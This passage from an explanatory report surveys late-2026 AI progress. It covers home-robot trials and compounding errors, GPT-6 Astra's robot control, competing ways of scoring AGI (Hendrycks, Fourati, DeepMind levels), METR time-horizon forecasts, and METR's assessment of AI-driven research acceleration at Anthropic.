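| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

This is good evidence that the videos help, since nothing else differed between the two versions. The 56% is harder to interpret because the robot had practised all three chores in other places, and Figure used a separately trained copy of the model for each one. The result therefore applies to new homes and new objects, but not to chores the robot had never been taught. Figure also ran the trial itself, and according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Still, 30 homes is an advance on the three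 in which the company Physical Intelligence tested *π0.5* (2025).

A model's developer may not know which tasks are new to it. A later Physical Intelligence model, π0.7, failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own but succeeded when a person coached it step by step. The company presented this as a new combination of familiar skills. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. Physical Intelligence concedes that, with so much varied data, it can hardly be certain which tasks are new.

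### How small errors add up

Figure's robot did worst at tidying toys, the chore with the most objects. It completed the whole chore 40% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 94% per toy if it had the same independent chance with each of the 14 toys. On the same assumption, its 62% success rate with four towels implies about 89% per towel. The robot was apparently better at handling a toy than a towel, but failed the toy chore more often because it had to succeed with 14 objects instead of four.

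If a robot completes each of a chore's n steps with probability p, and its failures are independent and it can't correct them, it completes the chore with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it would complete a 20-step chore 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To complete the chore 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of steps, failing about once in 2,000.

A good demonstration is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute video in January 2026, performing 61 separate actions without human help. A robot that gets each action right 95% of the time would complete such a run about once in 23 attempts, while one that gets each action right 99.9% of the time would complete it in 94% of attempts. A single successful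 video would look the same for either robot. Unlike its successor, Helix 02 also relied on training data from the places where it would work.

A robot that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a chore. If it can repair a failed step with probability r, each step eventually succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and r at 50%, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the robot completes the 20-step chore 60% of the time.

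Retrying a failed step may not help much, because a robot that sees nearly the same picture tends to make the same mistake. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment with a real robot making filter coffee. After the robot failed at one step in handling the filter, plain retries succeeded 14 times in 100. With an added component that used the history of the failed attempt to adjust the next one, retries succeeded 94 times in 100. At a second step, the numbers were 8 and 82. If the recovery rates from the first step applied to all 20 steps of the chore, the robot would complete it 42% of the time with plain retries and 94% of the time with the added component.

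Recovering from mistakes is hard for a robot to learn from demonstrations, because human demonstrators rarely make any. Larchenko's team found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. The contest has 100 chores, each with ten starting arrangements, and gives the robot 1.5 times the human demonstrators' average time. The team's entry came ninth and completed 27.3% of its attempts. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* completed 45.4%. Both figures come from the teams' own runs on the public test set.

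Larchenko and colleagues closely reviewed ten chores and attributed about 32 failures to inaccurate picking up and placing, about seven to doing things in the wrong order, and between four and five to falling over. A change in an object's position could also make the model fail. Its score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026, when seven of the ten arrangements had the tray on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm below its height in every demonstration. The lower shelf can't fully explain the drop, because the other three attempts also scored zero.

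Companies avoid much of this trouble by controlling the surroundings. Roboticists interviewed for *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), said that warehouse robots pick up and move thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability. One laundry robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, compared with about 89% per towel for Figure's robot in unfamiliar homes. BMW also prepared its factory for a ten-month trial of a Figure humanoid, adding safety barriers and improving the wireless network. The robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts. Companies cannot prepare every customer's home this way, and the robot maker 1X plans to let owners book a remote human expert to supervise its home robot during unfamiliar tasks.

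### A general-purpose model at the controls

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, yet it controlled robots surprisingly well. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers connected it to eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations or robot-specific training. It did have human-written instructions on matters such as joint limits, camera positions and sometimes where to grasp an object. An operator held an emergency stop, and trials normally had a one-hour limit.

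Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one robot, and completed nine of 23 navigation and search trials on another. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. The samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the results for rigid objects and for plugs.

Some of Astra's successes required more than copying a movement. When it had to put a flower in a vase, the camera on the arm holding the flower showed only the stem. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the vase's opening, then inserted the flower. On a one-armed robot, Astra never saw the opening and dropped the flower beside the vase, a failure that came at least partly from the robot's body.

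Astra's main practical weakness is speed. It spent about 90% of each run with the humanoid robot thinking, and a single object-handling trial took over an hour. Simulations can pause while Astra thinks, and allowing ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success rate on one benchmark because it had time to notice and correct mistakes. But real motors can overheat, which ended both attempts to collect flowers with a mobile robot. Some mistakes can't be corrected even with more time. In one simulated test, Astra tipped over a cup, stood it up and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid stayed on the table.

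Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for 14 BEHAVIOR chores that their vision-language-action model (VLA) did badly. After practising on other arrangements of the same chores, Astra met 64% of the goal conditions on average, against 11% for the VLA. The team had chosen these chores partly because Astra did better on them in trials, so the comparison is weak evidence about the other 86 chores. An attempt typically took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

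Researchers disagree about whether such models will replace VLAs. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objects that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot. Astra can also work with a VLA by checking and correcting the movements the VLA proposes.

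### Does a general system need a body?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called GPT-6 Astra AGI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Whatever definition he used can't have required the system to do physical tasks such as plugging in a lamp.

People who want the definition of AGI to include physical skills argue that most human work involves the body. Nurses, builders, cooks and cleaners depend on their hands, and even an office worker can make a bed in an unfamiliar home. If a measure leaves these skills out, a system could get full marks without being able to do most of the work people do. Taken literally, the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI would also include physical work.

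The opposing argument is that a system acting only through computers could still be general enough to matter. It could do research, run a business or break into a network, and pay people to do physical work, as Luna did in its shop. We also don't consider paralysed people less intelligent, which suggests that a body is closer to a tool than to a part of general ability.

That comparison works only if a body is all the models lack. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, people steered the same simulated robot through all 100 chores, so the robot's body can't explain why the models fail at most of them. The human operators may have had a better view, but much of the difference must come from competence. A person who couldn't use their hands could still steer that robot through a chore with suitable controls.

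Whether this competence belongs in a measure of generality depends on what the measure is for. An estimate of how many jobs AI could take over has to include physical work such as nursing and building, but an estimate of how soon AI could automate its own research can mostly leave such work out, at least until the research needs new laboratories, chip factories or power stations.

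## Scoring general ability as a percentage

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Jensen Huang called it AGI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and expresses a model's progress towards it as a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist known for his work on the theory of intelligence that the score is based on.

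### Ten abilities, ten points each

That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by comparing people's scores on many tests to see which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at recalling word lists also tend to recall pictures well, both tests probably draw on a shared memory ability. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, adapted the tests for AI and gave each ability a tenth of the total score.

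| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
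| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Twelve of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from the visual, auditory and mixed-media tests. The 2023 version of GPT-4 couldn't process images or sound, so it couldn't attempt these tasks. GPT-5 gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. Its retrieval score stayed low because it still made up facts. One test question is about how Napoleon won a campaign in South Africa, where he never fought.

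Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples and let graders use the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model. A score of 100% means mastering everything on the list, from calculus to keeping a musical beat, so many university graduates would probably fall short.

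Both scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely score higher. For example, the definition counts ARC-AGI puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, and models have become far better at those since GPT-5. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers recent models, rising from about 126 for GPT-4 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5. But no score on that index represents human ability, so it can't be used to measure how far models still are from it.

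### Why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories

The memory tests cover things that colleagues do for each other every day. A tester mentions an address and asks for it later in the day, asks for a summary of a novel draft discussed with the system the day before, or asks it to format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Four of the ten points are for linking things, such as a face with a name or a user with their preferences. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for exact recall.

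GPT-4 and GPT-5 got none of these points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that a model is "frozen" after training, meaning that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. Anything a user tells it is only in the context window, which is empty at the start of each new session. A model can therefore know the capital of every country from its training data but not a name that a user told it yesterday. It lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training.

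Developers can partly make up for this by keeping a long history in the context window, or by storing information outside the model for it to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength, such as handling a lot of text at once, to cover a weakness. Long contexts are expensive, and a model can lose track of details in them. An agent that adds 200,000 tokens a day will also fill a one-million-token window in five days. Todd estimates in the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* that a model's context holds about a week of experience.

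Notes can last much longer, but an agent has to check them at the right moment, which Luna failed to do with its attendance policy. Notes also work better for facts than for skills. An experienced editor, for example, probably couldn't write down everything that helps them notice a weak argument.

Whether a system that relies on notes deserves a zero depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying ability, since a workaround that passes a short test may fail after a few weeks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, measures only how well a system keeps track of information over time, and tests the system together with its built-in tools. Under that rule, an agent that reads a name from the notes it took yesterday has remembered it. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 in a harness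 would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory. Which rule is used could change a model's total by up to ten points.

By late 2026 the workarounds had improved, but there was little sign that the leading models could keep learning after release. GPT-6 Astra can save notes when its context fills up, and it invented useful notations for the ARC-AGI-3 games. But it discards these notations after use, so they don't build up from one task to the next, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. A person who had found a good notation for one game would probably try it in another.

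Hendrycks and colleagues mention one possible solution, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. In a common design, the original table of weights W stays fixed, and the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers. B and A together may need only about 65,000, so updating them takes much less computation. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning is the only missing ability that needs a research breakthrough, roughly as big as the one behind the first reasoning models. They expect ordinary engineering to deal with the rest.

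### What an average does with a zero

A future model that got full marks for nine of the ten abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90% and still forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

The problem comes from the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, which lets a high score in one ability make up for a low one in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. That hides just as much, because the model with nine perfect scores would get the same result as a program that can't do anything.

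Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between. The starting point is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. The lower p is, the more the weak abilities pull the result down. The formula doesn't work at p = 0 itself, but it approaches the geometric mean there, so Fourati uses that. The final measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

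| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, which would normally make its geometric mean (p = 0) zero. Fourati gets 16% instead because each zero is replaced with one-millionth of the full score to keep the formulas working. The result depends heavily on this replacement value, even though no memory test could detect the difference between such tiny scores. Using one-thousandth would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 31%, and using one-billionth would lower it to 8%.

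The drop from 58% to 24% is mostly due to one ability, storing memories. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for this ability and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, at 61%, but its final measure would be about 55%, more than double GPT-5's.

Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%. The score drops this far because GPT-5 got a zero on inferring a sorting rule from feedback, a test that counts for only a tenth of that ability. Splitting the abilities into smaller parts would probably reveal more zeros and lower the total further.

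Fourati supports the lower figure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This could easily be a coincidence, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

The choice of average also reflects a view about how abilities work together. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so someone who is excellent at mathematics rarely has almost no memory. Models have a jagged profile, far above human level in some skills and far below it in others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If they are right, a zero in one ability should greatly lower the overall score.

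Models have kept improving at many kinds of work despite the missing memory. The longest time horizons on METR's software tasks have grown more than tenfold since GPT-5, apparently without continual learning. Strong abilities can evidently compensate for a missing one in tasks that take people a few days. They may not in a job that lasts months, where a worker has to build on what they learned earlier. An average that suits one kind of work may therefore be misleading for another.

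The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable.

### Levels instead of a percentage

Google DeepMind's first framework avoided averages by using thresholds. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated systems by comparing them with people who have the relevant skill, except at the lowest level:

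| Level | Performance | Example in a single field |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | at least as good as the median skilled adult | voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | spelling and grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
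| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most mental tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. Todd reports that a 2025 update of the paper still gave AI systems that rating.

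Under this rule, a model can't make up for widespread weakness by excelling at a few tasks. But the rule is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues didn't provide a set of tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people also have gaps in their abilities. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the framework for treating generality as all or nothing. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five degrees of generality instead.

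Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. The performance levels measure competence, while this scale describes how people use a system, which depends partly on what they permit it to do. A hospital could have an expert-level system and still use it only as a consultant.

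In 2023 the paper listed fully autonomous agents as "not yet unlocked" and predicted that they would need Virtuoso AGI or better. Agents with much less general ability are now widely used. The prediction could still be right, because the top of the autonomy scale requires a system that acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to ask them. Companies still supervise their agents closely, and Luna didn't ask for help when its employee was late.

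Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework replaces the levels with a profile of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each ability, testers would calculate the percentage of people a system outperforms. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI.

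The comparison group can change a system's rating. A chess program that beats 70% of all adults but only 20% of regular players would be above the median in Burnell and colleagues' sample. It wouldn't be competent under Morris and colleagues' 2023 rule, because that rule would compare it only with people who can play.

Burnell and colleagues do not give a total score and have not scored any real models. The profiles in their paper are invented examples, because good tests are scarce for several abilities, including learning and metacognition. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore launched a public contest to create such tests.

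### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Before psychologists trust a test, they try it on a sample of the people it is for. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that they check whether its results are consistent and whether it measures what it claims to measure. An intelligence test that passes these checks with people may still fail them with machines. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) objects that nobody has shown the same score to mean the same thing in a person and in a model. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that testers would need to check this first.

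The same problem can arise between two models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that measures one model's uncertainty but another model's policy on when to refuse.

Khoja and Hiscott, who defend the ten-ability score, provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. When the models were given written descriptions of the same problems, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points, and the best of them beat most people. Psychologists use these puzzles to measure reasoning, but the picture version evidently also tested how well the models could see. Similarly, an engineer found that enlarging an ARC puzzle without changing its logic made the models much worse at it, while a person would hardly notice the difference.

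The objection is weaker when the score is only meant to show what a system can do. A model that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a practical weakness, whatever the reason. High scores are harder to interpret. A person's good result on a reasoning test is some evidence of ability in other situations, because researchers have found that such abilities go together in people. A model's good result may come from practising thousands of similar puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions or use new ones, which helps against memorised answers but can't show that the ability extends to other kinds of problem.

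### A list of abilities with little room for action

One of the planning tasks in *A Definition of AGI* is a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, where travel days count for both cities. The only direct flights are between London and the other two cities, and the traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The solution is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London on day 7 and fly to Bucharest on day 10. GPT-5 got full marks for planning. But the puzzle includes every condition, and nothing changes while the model works on it. A travel agent also has to find out what the client wants and rearrange the trip when an airline cancels a flight.

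Planning, adapting to feedback and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point out of 100. GPT-5 scored zero on the last two. A model could lose all three points and still score 97%. Aguilera Briones criticises the definition for leaving out autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals independently.

According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), CHC theory also covers psychomotor and kinesthetic abilities, which involve movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. They also say their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. They have separate names for an AI that can keep itself running indefinitely and for one that can replace almost all human labour.

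Their list could still indicate how well agents act if agents act well whenever the underlying abilities are good enough. Better memory and planning, for example, would probably help an agent run a shop. Todd doubts that a score of 100% would be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities may be hard to test. One of his examples of what models still did badly in early 2026 is organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which takes more than a couple of days and depends on other people.

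Burnell and colleagues give action more space but split it across several categories. They put controlling a body, operating a computer and using tools under generation, which covers only how well a system carries out an action. Deciding which action to take falls under reasoning and planning. This split could help testers find out why an agent failed. For instance, an agent that orders eggs for a kitchen without a stove may have used the ordering website perfectly but planned badly.

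*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) scores autonomy directly, as a separate number between 0 and 1. Ordinary office automation, at the bottom of the scale, scores at least 0.95 on scripted work, while a language-model agent one level higher needs only 0.5 on somewhat freer tasks. An autonomy score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the tasks vary, because a script can run without help all year and then break when someone moves a button. The next level requires continual learning, with the system improving for at least seven days in a row.

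Burnell and colleagues don't expect tests of separate abilities to replace trials of complete work, such as the Remote Labor Index. They think weak planning would probably hurt an agent on long tasks and weak social understanding would hurt it when dealing with people, but they say researchers still need to measure how strongly each ability affects real work.

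## Forecasts of when the gap will close

GPT-5's score of 57% on the ten abilities describes one model in 2025. To predict a date from results like this, a forecaster has to choose a measure, decide what level would count as general enough, and extend the trend to that level. The forecaster also has to guess whether progress will speed up or run into an obstacle.

### From 27 hours to a working year

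Forecasters often use METR's time horizon, because its unit, human working time, is intuitive and its record goes back to 2019. Suppose "general enough" means that an agent succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is

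n = log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

Multiplying n by the doubling time gives the wait. An employer who wants 80% reliability has to start from a shorter horizon, somewhere between two and a half and seven hours for the same model, and therefore needs more doublings:

| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (summer 2030) |
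| 2,000 hours, 80% success | 8.2–9.6 | 30–35 months (2029) | 57–68 months (2031–32) |

The exact task length chosen as the threshold makes fairly little difference to the forecast. Requiring AI to manage a three-year task instead of a one-year task adds only 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at the faster pace.

The choice of measure matters more. Redwood Research estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. An agent can write its own tests for such a task and use them to keep improving its solution for a very long time. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which would bring the date forward by 16 months at the faster pace. Measuring horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies would delay the date. Redwood Research thinks horizons there are two or three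 times shorter than on METR's tasks, while Naam estimates that they are 33 times shorter at OpenAI. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would delay the date by a year and a half at the faster pace or almost three years at the slower one.

The calculation also assumes that success keeps falling with task length in the same way at lengths far beyond any METR has tested. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the task set in use that March had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Progress may also be uneven. No trend line from spring 2026 would have predicted that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

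Very long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out that few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. A year of software work usually consists of pieces that several people can do at the same time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, and other agents could assign them and keep the records, they might make steady progress on projects of any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

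A time horizon of one working year would still apply only to software tasks. An agent that reached it might choose bad projects, and it wouldn't be able to fold a towel in an unfamiliar home.

### How recent forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. That day, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours at the median, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

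METR's staff had made their own guesses in an informal poll when the record time horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve of them gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They also gave only about a 60% chance that METR could report a clear answer. Their doubt was reasonable, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January that even the enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

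METR reported 27 hours in November, within three hours of Cotra's January median and between the poll's two thresholds. The March guess was almost two doublings above METR's figure, with six weeks of the year left.

This comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks. Across the old and new results, the horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, a doubling time of nearly eight months. METR's own trend on the new tasks has a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, the best model of February would have had a horizon of only about five hours on the new tasks, roughly the lower limit of the interval METR gave for Opus 4.6. The new tasks may therefore be harder for models than their human times suggest, in which case the March guess was closer than it seems and the January forecast was partly lucky. But the effect would have to be large to make the March guess correct.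 METR's previous revision lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57%, and undoing a reduction of that size would raise 27 hours to 63.

Cotra also listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't manage by the end of 2026, expecting to be wrong about one of them. They included writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish, and organising a typical wedding for 100 guests, including negotiating with caterers and photographers. AI easily managed the paper. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that AI is now solving Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. Organising a wedding is more like the work that went badly in Andon Labs' shops.

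A longer-range forecast, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, an event that the scenario puts 21 months after publication would come after 32 months, so the takeover of research would begin in late 2027 instead of January 2027 and end in mid-2029.

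The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. Part of that shortfall came from the benchmark's faulty tasks, which left an agent that solved the rest fairly with little chance of reaching 85%. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 also overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue, predicting a combined $17 billion for three AI companies that reached $30.5 billion.

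### The AI Futures model

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has replaced the scenario's original calculations with a mathematical model. The model predicts when AI will reach certain milestones if companies develop it as fast as they technically can. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute (computing power for training, adjusted for better algorithms) this requires, then simulates how quickly companies will get there, including the help they get from AI along the way.

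At first the group used METR's horizon to set the requirement. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement, which rests on his impression of one model, accounts for about six months of that change, given a four-month doubling time.

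The group admits that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one of which uses AI companies' revenue. They prefer the other, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

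wait = D × log₂((u* − 1) / (u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that current uplift was 2, that coding would count as automated at an uplift of 20, and that the excess of uplift over 1 would double every 5 months. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The evidence for today's uplift is poor. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 and leaving the rest unchanged, the date moves to spring 2029. Starting from 4, it moves to early autumn 2027. The full model, which combines all three methods with each author's own weights, gave these dates in August:

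| Automated Coder by | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Three months later, a study by METR led the group to bring its forecasts forward. Anthropic had invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From August to October 2026, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

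The main public evidence of a speed-up is an index that combines the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including some the company hasn't released. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

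The result depends on the choice of data and method. Other analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Rodriguez reports another explanation from the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump also gives a factor of about 1.4. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

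METR's best answer to these objections may be in evidence that outsiders can't read. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the benchmark index was the main reason METR could publish for its conclusion, not its main reason overall. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too.

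Both points are reasonable, but outsiders still have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic now agrees that the pace has roughly doubled. Rodriguez reports that, in its filing for a stock market listing, the company says it has passed its own threshold of two years of progress in one year. In October, however, Google DeepMind had found no significant overall acceleration.

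### Why feedback would bend the trend

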